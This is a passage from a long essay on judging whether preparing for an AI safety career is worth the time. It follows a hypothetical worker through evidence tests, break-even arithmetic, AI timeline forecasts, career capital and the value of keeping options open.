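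Collier also describes "straw in the wind" tests, which are weak in both directions, and "doubly decisive" tests, which confirm one explanation and eliminate the others. The test in the last row of the table falls between these two, and either result would move her belief a good deal.

How strong a test is depends on what else we know. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies carrying an unusual surgical knife on the night his horse disappears. If a trainer would hardly ever carry such a knife, it is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse. If carrying one is only somewhat odd, the knife could be a coincidence. Similarly, a job offer from an AI safety organisation looks like a smoking gun for Hanna's plan, but it becomes weaker evidence once we learn that the founder is her old flatmate.

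Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three such results, each one and a half times as likely if the plan works as if it doesn't, would raise Hanna's confidence in the plan from 50% to 77%. Her three certificates can't do this because they all come from the same habit of finishing courses, so she learns almost nothing from the second and third that she didn't learn from the first.

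### How a claim becomes untestable

Most untestable claims didn't start out that way. Somebody made a prediction, it began to look doubtful, and they adjusted the claim.

The date is the easiest thing to adjust. Suppose that at month 12 Hanna says these things take two years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts defended their failed forecasts. A summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three of their defences: they were off on timing, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. Any of these may be true. But if month 24 is a fresh test with the same probabilities as before, another miss should lower her belief from 25% to 10%. If she moves the date without lowering her belief, she is ignoring the evidence from the first year.

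Hanna can also change her account of how the plan helps. The student group was supposed to send people into AI safety jobs, but when nobody goes, she can say its purpose is to make future civil servants better informed. That might be a good purpose, but the group has no record of achieving it, and she should start with only as much confidence in the new claim as she would have had before the old one failed. Sometimes people replace a claim with a weaker one. In a forum discussion about measuring training programmes, one participant said that the programmes work, and that anyone who disagreed would have to accept that they certainly weren't hurting anyone. That is a different claim, and it also needs evidence.

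Counting only successes is a harder mistake to notice, because each success is real. Suppose one able young person in 100 would do something important in AI safety without any help. A programme that admits 300 such people and adds nothing would still have a 95% chance of at least one impressive graduate. To judge whether that graduate is evidence that the programme helped, we need to know how many people took part and roughly how many would have succeeded anyway.

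Finally, the benefit may be too diffuse to detect. Hanna might say that her group improves how the whole university thinks about AI. Suppose it changes the minds of 100 of the 20,000 students, or half a percent. That would be a fine achievement for a small group, but if she surveyed 400 students chosen at random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, ten times the size of the effect. She might never detect a real benefit of this kind. In that case she would have no evidence either way, and she should keep the level of confidence that her general reasons gave her.

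### When "cover" is the right word

Anyone who calls a justification "cover" is claiming that people give it to protect the work from questions rather than to guide it. That claim about their motives needs evidence, just as Hanna's claims do.

Extending a deadline once is weak evidence that a plan is cover. Suppose sincere people extend their first deadline half the time, and people who use a plan as cover do so 95% of the time. A colleague who thought it 10% likely that Hanna's plan was cover should raise that to about 17% when she extends the date once. After four extensions the same arithmetic gives 59%, but this is too high, because a sincere person who underestimates every task will keep missing deadlines. Hanna may also be procrastinating.

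Other behaviour separates the two better. An uncertain person who misses a target usually changes something, such as the course she takes or the people she asks for advice, and claims less than she did before. It is more suspicious if Hanna's work stays exactly the same while its justification changes, or if she turns down a quick check. Emailing her former members would take an hour. If people have asked her to do it for three years and she always has a reason to wait, "we can't know yet" has become an excuse, even if she hasn't noticed.

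It matters when someone first claims a diffuse benefit. If Hanna said from the start that the effect on each student would be too small to measure, and asked for a small budget to match, she was being honest about her uncertainty. But if she mentioned the wider university only when she learned that none of her members had gone into AI safety, that benefit looks more like a replacement for the one that didn't happen.

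Lakatos thought that new research programmes may need decades to get going, and that it isn't dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its record is public. The condition of a public record suits careers well. Allowing decades is harder to justify for someone preparing for a danger she expects within ten years, because by her own account the work would come too late.

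A missing evaluation is much weaker grounds for the accusation. One evaluator audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found none that had specified its outcome measures before a cohort began. A programme outside the audit replied that it had fixed its measures before surveying its alumni, which stops it from choosing whichever measure came out best. The evaluator pointed out that the audited programmes are mostly small, fast-moving organisations whose staff have no training in evaluation and no spare time. Funders had also given large sums to some of them without a published evaluation, so they had little incentive to commission one. Without evaluations, their claims remain untested. She has offered to help design a study, and if a programme refused such an offer without giving a reason, that would be stronger evidence for the accusation than a missing evaluation.

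### If success is rare and large

People who run training programmes have a good objection to most tests of this kind. An organiser of one AI safety course says that it admits about 15 people mainly to reach the best three, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. If most of the value comes from a few exceptional people, most participants will achieve little even in an excellent programme, so a series of disappointing results is weak evidence that the programme is failing.

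The more participants there are without a major result, the more their failure counts against the plan. Suppose the organiser claims that one participant in 60 should produce a major result. If participants succeed or fail independently, the chance that *n* of them produce none is (59/60)^*n*. For 60 participants this is 36%, so a single cohort of 60 without a major result is only weak evidence against the claim. For 180 it is about 5%, and for 300 it is about 0.6%.

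Suppose a supporter is 90% sure that one in 60 participants produces a major result, and thinks that if this is wrong the true rate is more like one in 600. At that lower rate, 300 participants would produce no major result about 61% of the time. After seeing none, the supporter's confidence in the original claim should fall from 90% to about 9%. "Impact is rare" is therefore a good answer to a critic after one cohort but not after five, unless the organiser now says that impact is rarer than one in 60. In that case, the programme is worth less than its funders thought when they paid for it.

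The figure of 0.6% depends on two assumptions that organisers can fairly question. First, successes may come in clusters. If a quarter of cohorts have an outstanding mentor and produce four major results each, while the rest produce none, the average is still one major result per 60 participants, but the chance of five empty cohorts in a row is 24%. Second, results take time. Someone who helps to run a research fellowship estimates that its most important results, such as new organisations, come 6 to 18 months after the fellowship ends. If only 120 of the 300 participants finished long enough ago, the chance of no major result among them is 13%. An organiser who expects clusters or delays can say so before the results come in and choose the number of cohorts accordingly.

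Organisers also have to define a major result in advance, because among 300 able people they will always find someone whose work they can describe as important in hindsight.

None of this helps Hanna with her own career, because she has only one. If her plan gives her a one-in-60 chance of a major result, she will most likely never produce one, even if she was right to try. If she started out 50% confident in the plan, failing would lower her confidence only to 49.6%. She therefore needs to test for something more common that a major result depends on. For example, people who make important discoveries about AI models have nearly always finished a smaller project first, so she can check whether she is finishing smaller projects.

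Programmes can do the same. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. If a similar programme claims a rate of 5% and the claim is true, there is about a 5% chance that none of 60 participants will become a researcher. One cohort of that size can therefore test this claim about as well as three can test the claim about major results. Finding out whether the camp caused those careers would take a comparison group.

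A critic of the assessment objected that it should value the research produced instead of counting researchers, because a few researchers do most of the valuable work. That would be better if anyone could do it reliably. Until then, the count can serve as a hoop test. A programme meant to produce great researchers has failed if it produces no researchers, but producing thirty doesn't show that any of them is great.

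### Writing it down

People seem more likely to give up on a failing plan if they commit in advance to targets it must meet, though the evidence is mixed. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to stop decision-makers from investing more in a losing course of action. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets and agree beforehand to change policy if they were missed. Making a bad outcome less threatening also worked well, as did judging people on how they made the decision instead of on how it turned out.

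Other researchers later studied managers deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product, and found that a stopping rule the managers had chosen for themselves did little good. The managers distorted the information they received so that the product looked more successful than it was. Hanna could similarly persuade herself that she has met her target, so she should let somebody else judge the result, preferably a person who doesn't work in AI safety and won't mind disappointing her. She can also make a bad result less threatening by deciding now what job she would pursue next.

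The judge needs a threshold that leaves little room for interpretation. A manager who recruits technical staff described a hiring round that failed because the interviewers disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and their combined scores hid the disagreement. If Hanna asked two friends whether she had done "serious work", they could disagree in the same way. She can test her wording by describing three borderline cases to each friend and checking whether their answers match. The wording also affects the probabilities. If a post on her own blog counted as published work, she would almost certainly pass whether or not the plan was working, so the test would be useless.

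The whole commitment fits on a page:

| Item | Hanna's entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | My courses are making me able to do useful work testing AI models, so someone will pay me for such work or publish it. |
| Date | 31 December 2027, twelve months after I start. |
| Threshold | One paid piece of work of at least 40 hours, or one analysis accepted by an editor or reviewer I don't know. My own blog doesn't count. |
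| Who judges | My cousin, who works in insurance and has no stake in AI safety. |
| What happens on failure | My belief in the plan goes from 50% to 25%. I book no more courses, and I apply for five statistics jobs in January. I return to the plan only with a new prediction that explains the miss and could itself fail. |

Hanna emails the page to her cousin on the day she writes it, so that she can't move the date later without his knowing.

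## Working out how much preparation is worth its time

Hanna could pass her own test and still have spent the year badly. Paid work by month 12 would suggest that her courses had taught her to test AI models, but she would have given up a year of whatever she could have done without them. To judge whether preparing is worth a year, she has to compare the career she would have if she started direct work now with the one she would have if she prepared first.

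### The break-even point

Let *T* be the number of useful years she has left. They might end because she retires, because AI does the work better than she can, or because other people have already made the decisions she hoped to influence. Let *d* be the years she spends preparing. Count her yearly output if she starts now as 1, and call her average yearly output after preparing *m*. Starting now gives her *T* in total and preparing first gives her *m* × (*T* − *d*), so preparing pays only if

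*m* > *T* / (*T* − *d*)

If she has four useful years, one year of preparation has to make her more than 1.33 times as productive. Three years would have to make her more than four times as productive, because she would have only one year left to do the work of four. If she has twenty useful years, three years of preparation only have to make her more than 1.18 times as productive.

80,000 Hours' *Career capital* does a similar calculation for a five-year horizon and concludes that a year of preparation is worthwhile if it makes someone 30% more productive for the other four. That is right by a small margin, since four years at 1.3 times normal productivity yield 5.2 years' worth of work, against 5 for starting at once. If the preparation takes fifteen months instead of twelve, as it easily might, the total falls to about 4.9.

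The factor *m* has to average over success and failure. Suppose Hanna thinks a two-year master's degree gives her a 40% chance of a job where she would get three times as much done, and otherwise leaves her output unchanged. Then *m* is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. With four useful years, the degree needs a factor of 2 to be worth its time, so it falls short. If she had used 3, the figure for success, she would have thought the degree was easily worth it.

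Some people also lose interest in the work while they are away preparing for it. Adekoya, Tan and B., in an EA Forum critique of career-capital advice, think their community underrates this risk. If preparation would double people's output but 30% of them never come back, it multiplies average output by 1.4. People who start at once sometimes drift away too, so only the difference between the two dropout rates should count against preparing.

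Doctorates do badly by this calculation. According to American figures in 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, the median student takes 5.7 years to complete a doctoral programme, and an older study found that only 56% had finished within ten years. If a doctorate takes six of twenty useful years, students must on average be 1.43 times as productive in the remaining fourteen to make up for the lost time. If those who never finish gain nothing, a completed doctorate has to make people about 1.77 times as productive, or 3.7 times if they have only ten useful years.

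This undervalues doctorates, because many people who quit do so early, and students publish research along the way. If someone produces a fraction *w* of her normal output while preparing, the break-even factor falls to (*T* − *w* × *d*) / (*T* − *d*). If she produces half her normal output during a six-year doctorate, the break-even factor over twenty years is 1.21 instead of 1.43.

But people who start now also improve. If Hanna's yearly output over four years of direct work rose from 1 to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, she would produce 5.2 in total. To match that after a year of preparation, she would have to average 1.73 over the remaining three years. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote its career guide, says he would probably have expected a job in investing to build more career capital than starting a nonprofit. Looking back, he thinks the nonprofit taught him more.

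Most people can do something useful now. If Hanna couldn't, any preparation that worked at all would be better than starting. Organisations in the field need people to run offices and hire staff, and an actuary can donate. In a podcast interview, Todd told Qureshi (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had described about thirty promising projects but said it had enough staff for only one or two of them in the next quarter. Hanna's "output now" is the best of these alternatives, even if it isn't the job she wants.

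### How much people gain

The formula also gives the shortest horizon over which a given gain makes up for the time spent preparing. For one year of preparation, *T* has to be more than *m* / (*m* − 1). A 30% gain therefore requires a horizon of about 4.3 years, and a 6% gain requires almost 18.

Those two percentages come from American colleges. Bryan Caplan, an economist whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimates that each of the first three years of college raises earnings by about 6% and the final year by about 30%. He attributes the jump to the diploma, which employers reward regardless of what the student learned. A diploma might therefore get Hanna into a government post without making her any better at the job.

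Ordinary experience also raises pay, by about 3.3% a year for American workers between 25 and 34. A year of study that added only that much would need a horizon of about 31 years to be worth its time. Adekoya and colleagues suspect that pay rises with age partly because of hierarchy, so earnings may overstate how much people get better at their work. Nobody seems to have measured the gain from preparing for AI safety work, so Hanna will have to guess hers.

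### When the number of years is uncertain

Nobody knows *T* either. Suppose Hanna is considering three years of preparation and thinks it equally likely that she has four useful years or twenty. She should average the years under each choice. If she starts now, she has 12 useful years on average. If she prepares first, she has one or seventeen, which average nine. Her break-even factor is therefore 12/9, or 1.33. Averaging the break-even factors for the two cases, 4 and 1.18, would give 2.59, which is too high.

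The bar is much lower than 2.59 because preparation takes her three years in either case, and in the long case she has far more work that can benefit from it.

But a year of work may be worth more in the short case. If AI advances that quickly, fewer people will have worked on the problem and governments will have had less time to prepare. Suppose a year in the short case counts five times as much. Starting now is then worth (5 × 4 + 20) / 2 = 20, and the time left after preparing is worth (5 × 1 + 17) / 2 = 11. The factor she needs rises to 20/11, or 1.82.

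| Useful years left | Factor needed for one year of preparation | Factor needed for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Twenty | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Four or twenty, equally likely | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| The same, with years in the short case worth five times as much | 1.18 | 1.82 |

The argument that preparing is pointless because timelines are short relies on the first row, which requires near certainty that they are short. If short and long timelines are equally likely, three good years of preparation could still be worthwhile. If the short case also matters five times as much, those three years have to nearly double her output, which is a lot to expect from a course of study, while a single year has to add only 18%. Short timelines are therefore a much better reason to prepare quickly than to skip preparation.

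80,000 Hours suggests averaging the scenarios into one effective horizon. This gives the right answer as long as the preparation is no longer than the shortest scenario, but it is too strict for a six-year doctorate. An average horizon of 12 years would require a factor of 2. The correct factor is 12/7, or about 1.71, because Hanna can't lose six years in the scenario where she has only four.

### Planning for a later date

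In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three timelines. In the shortest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the longest, progress stalls, perhaps for several decades, because current methods stop yielding gains and computing power becomes too expensive.

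His argument for planning around the first is that the world would be least prepared for it. His argument for planning around the second is that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a college student, who may not have graduated by 2029. It could therefore be worth gambling on having those ten years.

Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how likely she is to get the post. This example keeps the even odds of four or twenty useful years, and assumes that ten years in government would multiply her output by ten if she reached an influential position and otherwise leave it unchanged. She then needs about a 16% chance of reaching one to do as well as she would by starting now. If years in the short case count five times as much, she needs a one-in-three chance. The required chance is somewhat lower if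 her junior jobs are useful in themselves, but most people who join a civil service don't reach influential positions.

Todd concludes that people should plan for a date a little later than the shortest timeline. The best year for someone's impact comes when the percentage gain in her ability from waiting no longer makes up for the percentage loss in the value of help, rather than where the two curves cross, as Todd suggests. If help loses 20% of its value each year, waiting is worthwhile only while another year makes her more than 25% more able, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Someone early in her career might improve that fast for a year or two. An established official is unlikely to, and Todd thinks that such people can concentrate on the short timeline.

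The calculations so far treat all the years within one timeline as equally important. A 2026 essay on AI policy careers argues that some years will matter much more than others. Its author contrasts an old model, in which people have about the same impact each year for thirty years, with a new one, in which most of their impact comes in a few short windows that nobody can reliably predict. He compares these windows to March 2020, when some people mattered because they had spent years writing pandemic plans and others because they were well placed and reacted quickly. He thinks a six-year doctorate makes sense on the old model but seems insane on the new one.

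If some years matter more than others, that can strengthen the case for preparation or rule it out. Suppose Hanna has four useful years and one of them matters five times as much as each of the others. If the important year is the last, three years of preparation must make her work 1.6 times as valuable to break even. If it is the first, they must make it 8 times as valuable. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign treaties, which is a reason to prepare for them. But as the policy essayist points out, Hanna won't know the date. This seems to count most heavily against preparation she can't interrupt, and much less against learning while working in a relevant office.

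He also says he has seen many people go from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow policy question within twelve months. He advises readers to study these people, but warns that readers are not those people. Like Bergal, he gives success stories without reporting how many others tried.

In 2023 a writer who didn't find her first job along these lines until thirty defended patience, arguing that longer working lives leave room for twists and turns. She had dropped out of one doctorate and worked in hospitality, where she learned to stand up to people. An economics student in the first year of a doctorate worried that their research might take effect too late to help. The writer thought a catastrophe during the degree was unlikely. The student replied that even without one, spending half the remaining time on a doctorate was questionable if AGI was ten years away. The arithmetic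 supports the student, because a doctorate that takes five of the ten years has to double what the student achieves in each remaining year just to break even, whether or not anything goes wrong before graduation.

### What the forecasts imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the forecasts most favorable to long preparation. It defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, was 2047.

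These dates are a poor guide to Hanna's *T*, because AI could take over testing models long before it outperforms good professionals in every occupation. The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI is improving. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. One model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

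Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. His evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research includes an assessment by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. Todd heard much the same from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the spring. He also cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who estimated a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

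Others who follow the field closely expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

This disagreement affects the case for three years of preparation less than one might expect. Suppose Hanna has two useful years left if an explosion comes before 2029, and twenty otherwise. At Erdil's 20%, preparation is worth its time if it makes each of her remaining years at least 1.21 times as valuable. At Kokotajlo's 50%, the figure is 1.29. If years in the short case count five times as much, the figures rise to 1.32 and 1.76. The extra weight hardly matters at Erdil's odds, but at Kokotajlo's it decides whether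 many plans are worthwhile. Hanna should probably spend more time working out whether she could do anything valuable in the next two years than refining her guess about when AGI will arrive.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, sets a sensible standard for plans made under this uncertainty. Its author thinks fully automated AI research in 2027 is less likely than not, but far from remote. He considers it a bad plan to presume that full automation will take longer, or to have no fallback if it does.

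### What a skill or a contact has made possible

Preparation can raise *m* only by letting someone do something she couldn't do before. 80,000 Hours now divides career capital into skills, connections, credentials, character and runway, which is the time a person could comfortably live without an income. Adekoya and colleagues point out that these have no common unit, and that each gives access to some opportunities and not others. Although Hanna can't add them up, she can ask which opportunities each one has opened to her.

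| Kind of capital | Easy to record | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A course certificate | She finished a piece of work that she had tried and failed to do a year ago. |
| Connection | A list of people she has met | Someone did her a favour that he wouldn't have done for a stranger. |
| Credential | A degree | An employer that screens out people without it gave her an interview. |
| Character | Her own opinion that she has matured | A colleague trusted her with something confidential, and she kept it so. |
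| Runway | £12,000 in savings | She took a three-month trial that she couldn't have afforded before. |

Before she starts on a credential, she can look up whether the last ten people who got the job she wants had it. 80,000 Hours describes Lauren Kuhns, who finished a psychology doctorate and found it didn't help much with the jobs that interested her. It also often meets people with graduate degrees or long work experience who wrongly think they need another degree to enter policy. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she joined a technology policy fellowship, and less than two years later she was working on committee hearings about high-risk virus research.

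80,000 Hours suggests asking whether you would still want a job if you could never tell anyone you had done it. This question separates skill from prestige well, but it undervalues credentials, which work only if other people know about them. Some credentials do lead to opportunities.

Networking is harder to judge because one conversation can matter more than a hundred others. Todd says that meeting the philosopher Toby Ord in 2009 shaped his whole career, and that they met because Todd went to a lot of talks outside his course. Another graduate in the 80,000 Hours guide, Elena, drove to Washington, slept on a friend's couch and had coffee with everyone she had managed to contact. One meeting led to an internship, and at 21 she was working on pandemic prevention at the White House. That meeting passes the test because she could name the job it led to.

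Hanna has been to five conferences. For each person she met, she should write down anything they did because they knew her, such as telling her about an unadvertised job or talking her out of a bad project. She also needs to know whether she could have got the same help without meeting them. Daniel Ziegler got into AI safety after emailing Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, to ask how to enter the field. He spent six weeks working through 20 to 30 papers with a housemate, and OpenAI's safety team hired him.

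She could send one specific question to ten people she has met and ten comparable people she hasn't. If six of the first group answer and five of the second, the conferences have made little visible difference to her access. A sample this small can't reveal a modest advantage, but nine replies against two would be hard to explain by luck.

She shouldn't require too large a benefit before counting the conferences as worthwhile. Five conferences might have taken twenty working days, or about 9% of a year. Even if she has only four useful years, they were worth the time if they raise her later output by a little over 2%, and a single good introduction could do that. A year spent mainly on meeting people would need to raise it by 33%, the same as any other year of preparation.

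### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Career capital is flexible if it helps in many jobs, and narrow if it helps in only a few. Two years at a management consultancy build mostly flexible capital, while learning to design tests for dangerous abilities in AI models builds narrow capital. For years, 80,000 Hours' career guide led many readers to favour flexible capital.

In its December 2017 review, 80,000 Hours found that its guide had led some engaged readers to focus on consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, according to *Our mistakes*. It thought these were rarely the best first jobs for people who wanted to work on its top problems. The guide had put too much emphasis on flexibility, and the website had listed consulting and technology start-ups at the top of its career ranking. 80,000 Hours concluded that narrow career capital in a top problem area was usually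 more useful, and that people could often build it in jobs that already had a high impact. It also judged that the disadvantages of delay had grown in some of the paths it recommended.

The organisation planned to publish a clarification the next month. A year later the old article was still up and misrepresented its views. The organisation had drafted two long replacements but published neither, because Todd lacked the time to finish them. It had added a note to the top of the page, and admitted in its 2018 review that it should have done so a year earlier. Some readers presumably chose jobs in the meantime based on advice the organisation no longer believed, though the review gives no estimate of how many.

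The case for narrow capital follows from the same averaging as before. Suppose a year of consulting would make Hanna 30% more productive in whatever she did next, while a year of learning to test models would double her output in that job and add nothing elsewhere. The narrow year is better if she has more than a 30% chance of ending up in model testing. Someone with no idea what she wants to do might reasonably take the consulting job, and the 2017 review made an exception for people who were very uncertain. Keeping options open is valuable, but that doesn't make the most general job the best choice for someone who already has a good guess about what she'll do.

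Todd's *Career capital* (2026), in the version 80,000 Hours published in May, warns against both mistakes. It begins with Kate, who went straight to a nonprofit, soon reached a ceiling and had to return to the corporate world for training. Then it compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at Deloitte followed by a nonprofit. The time at Deloitte makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior role, because otherwise the person has given up two years of impact for nothing.

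In its new guide, 80,000 Hours says that many people it has worked with learned a lot at large firms and later moved to something more meaningful, but that other routes are often faster. It suggests that people who can't find one of those routes spend three to twelve months building a skill that employers value and that they can prove they have. In his interview, Todd sets out a quicker sequence for entering AI work: taking a crash course, talking to people at organisations that might hire you, asking what would put you in the best position within three months, and applying widely. He acknowledges that many of these jobs attract many applicants for each place, and suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two building a useful skill.

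### Skills that AI may learn first

Narrow capital is riskier than it was in 2017 because AI may acquire the skill before the person has used it. Todd gives a hypothetical case in which the share of a job that AI can do grows eightfold each year. If AI can do 0.5% of the job when someone starts a three-year degree, a share she would hardly notice, it can do 4% after one year, 32% after two, and nearly all of it by the time she graduates.

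But a skill can become more valuable while AI takes over the work around it. Todd says AI agents now write so much code that engineers struggle to review it all, which makes people who can review it well more useful. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large AI experiments. He doubts this will make the models dramatically different in nature, and expects good ideas to become much more valuable than good software.

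For Hanna, this is a reason to spend less time learning to write test code and more on deciding which tests would settle an argument and whether their results mean what they appear to. She could spend three months on her earlier idea of checking published tests, with an AI agent doing most of the programming. If she has four useful years left, those months would need to raise her later output by about 7% to make up for the time spent. A two-year master's degree would have to double it, or raise it by 20% if she thinks she is equally likely to have four or twenty useful years left. Unless she can name a job she could get with the degree but not after the three months, she should try the three months first.

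## Putting a value on keeping options open

Hanna might answer that she wants the master's degree because she can't name the job yet. With a degree she could go into model testing, AI policy or something she hasn't heard of, and she would choose once she knew more. She would be claiming that the degree has option value. Economists worked out what option value depends on by studying quite different decisions, such as whether to build on wild land.

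### Wild land and widgets

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that an owner can build on now, or leave alone and decide about later. Building is permanent, and the owner doesn't yet know what the buildings will be worth. Suppose they will turn out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and the wilderness is worth 4. An owner who goes by averages builds today, because 5 is more than 4. An owner who waits to find out builds only if the buildings are worth 10. She gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 7. If *B* is the value of the buildings, *W* the value of the wilderness and E an average over what might happen, the news is worth

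E[max(*B*, *W*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*W*]) = 7 − 5 = 2

This value can't be negative, because an owner who hears the news can always ignore it. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In Fisher's simplified version, a company can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Say the factory costs 400 and the interest rate is 25%. A widget sells for 100 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal probability.

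| What the company does | Profit in today's money |
|---|---|
| Builds now | 100 |
| Waits a year and builds only if the price has risen | 140 |
| Waits a year and builds whatever the price | 80 |

The company gains 40 by waiting only if it would refuse to build at the low price. If its managers have already promised the town a factory, the company loses 20 by waiting.

Fisher argued that the two theories are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them more finely. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning to someone who will wait anyway, here 140 − 80 = 60. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, here 60 minus the 20 lost through delay, or 40. People choosing a career need the net figure, because waiting uses up years they could have worked.

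### A formula for careers

Suppose a think tank has offered Hanna a job in AI policy. She could take it, or spend a year on short placements to find out whether she would do better at testing models. Count what she would get done in a year at the think tank as one unit. The year of placements is then worth

*p* × *s* × *g* × *L* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance of learning that the other path is better, *s* is the chance that she would then switch, *g* is the extra output per year if she did, *L* is the number of useful years left after the wait, and *c* is the loss from waiting.

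If she has four useful years, waiting leaves three and loses one unit. Suppose there is a 20% chance she learns that model testing is better, and that switching to it would add two units a year. If she is certain to switch in that case, the option is worth 0.2 × 1 × 2 × 3 − 1 = +0.2. If she is only 50% likely to switch, it is worth −0.4. To break even, she must be at least 83% likely to switch, which is demanding because by then she would have friends, a flat and perhaps another job offer.

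The formula counts everything she would gain by switching as a benefit of the year of placements. That is right only if taking the think-tank job would close the other path. If she had an even chance of learning the same thing at the think tank and moving anyway, the placements would add only half as much. In that case, she would lose 0.4 by waiting even if she were certain to switch.

### When an option is worth little

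Waiting is worthless unless Hanna could learn something in the meantime that would change her mind. The OECD says in its account of cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility alter the usual decision rule only when there is also a chance to learn more. Two years of pricing car insurance would keep Hanna employable but teach her almost nothing about whether she is good at testing AI models. Management consulting has a milder version of this problem. Consultants see several industries, but they don't try out the job they might eventually want, and 60-hour weeks leave them little time to look into it. If Hanna can't name something she expects to find out, *p* is close to zero and waiting leaves her worse off.

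An option can also expire before she uses it. If Hanna had two useful years left after the wait instead of three, she would lose 0.2 units overall by waiting, even if she were sure to switch. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If half the people in Hanna's position lost their option this way before they could switch, the expected gain would fall from 1.2 units to 0.6, again less than she would give up by waiting. Another commenter replied that newcomers don't need five years of experience to contribute, and that able ones will use the models to improve. People in the same discussion agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, so her option on policy may last longer than her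 option on research.

Some options have known deadlines. Consulting firms tend to make offers around September, while many other employers and graduate schools decide between December and February, so a student may have to answer the consultants before hearing from anyone else. Academic careers usually have to begin soon after the doctorate, so 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to keep your options open* recommends testing other careers before or during it.

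Switching also tends to get harder. After a few years as an actuary, Hanna would have a higher salary to give up, and colleagues who respected her for something she was about to stop doing. Suppose she has ten useful years, each year of waiting costs one unit, and the other path would still add two units a year. With some invented probabilities, the length of the wait matters a great deal:

| Years before she decides | Chance she learns the other path is better | Chance she then switches | Value of waiting |
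|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 90% | +2.2 |
| Two | 30% | 75% | +1.6 |
| Three | 35% | 60% | −0.1 |

She learns more in three years than in one but is still worse off, because she is less likely to use what she has learned and has less time left to use it.

Finally, Hanna may no longer want to reduce risks from AI when the time comes to decide. If there is a 20% chance that her commitment will have faded by then, she should multiply *s* by 0.8. In its early advice, 80,000 Hours treated changes in values as a reason to stay flexible, since someone who came to care more about animals, for example, could work for them instead. Hanna might be glad to have that freedom, but she can't count it as a way of reducing risk from AI.

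### The claim that flexibility matters several times more

In its early years, 80,000 Hours thought options were worth far more than these examples suggest. Its article *How important is keeping your options open?* concluded that flexibility was at least about as important as immediate impact for most people trying to do as much good as possible, and likely to be several times more important for some of them.

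The number came from an informal poll of several people who had worked on comparing causes. The writer asked how much more effective they expected the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to be in two years. They answered 50% to 300%, and several expected similar increases to continue for much longer. The writer reasoned that if careers were similar, people who couldn't switch causes after two years would lose 30–70% of their annual impact. Over ten years, those who could switch would have six times as much impact as those who couldn't.

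The article doesn't show how it got six, but the figure fits a best available option that doubles in value every two years. Someone who always moved to the best option would produce 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units over five two-year periods, against 5 for someone who stayed put. The ratio would be 2.6 at the low end of the poll and 68 at the high end. The estimate varies too much with a few people's guesses for a graduate to use it to decide how much immediate impact to give up.

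In its follow-up article, 80,000 Hours assumed that an option twice as good would come along every five years. Over forty years, a person who never switched would produce 8 units, one who switched once would produce 15, and one who switched every time would produce 255. On this slower schedule, switching yields 1.5 times as much after ten years, instead of six times as much. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours concedes that the people polled were probably biased, but argues that even their lowest answer was a strong reason to keep options open.

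Both calculations assume that the person notices every better option, always takes it and loses nothing by moving. If each move lost the person a full year's work in the new job, the 255 would fall only to 204. The doubling matters far more than this loss, because half of the 255 comes from the final five years, after seven doublings.

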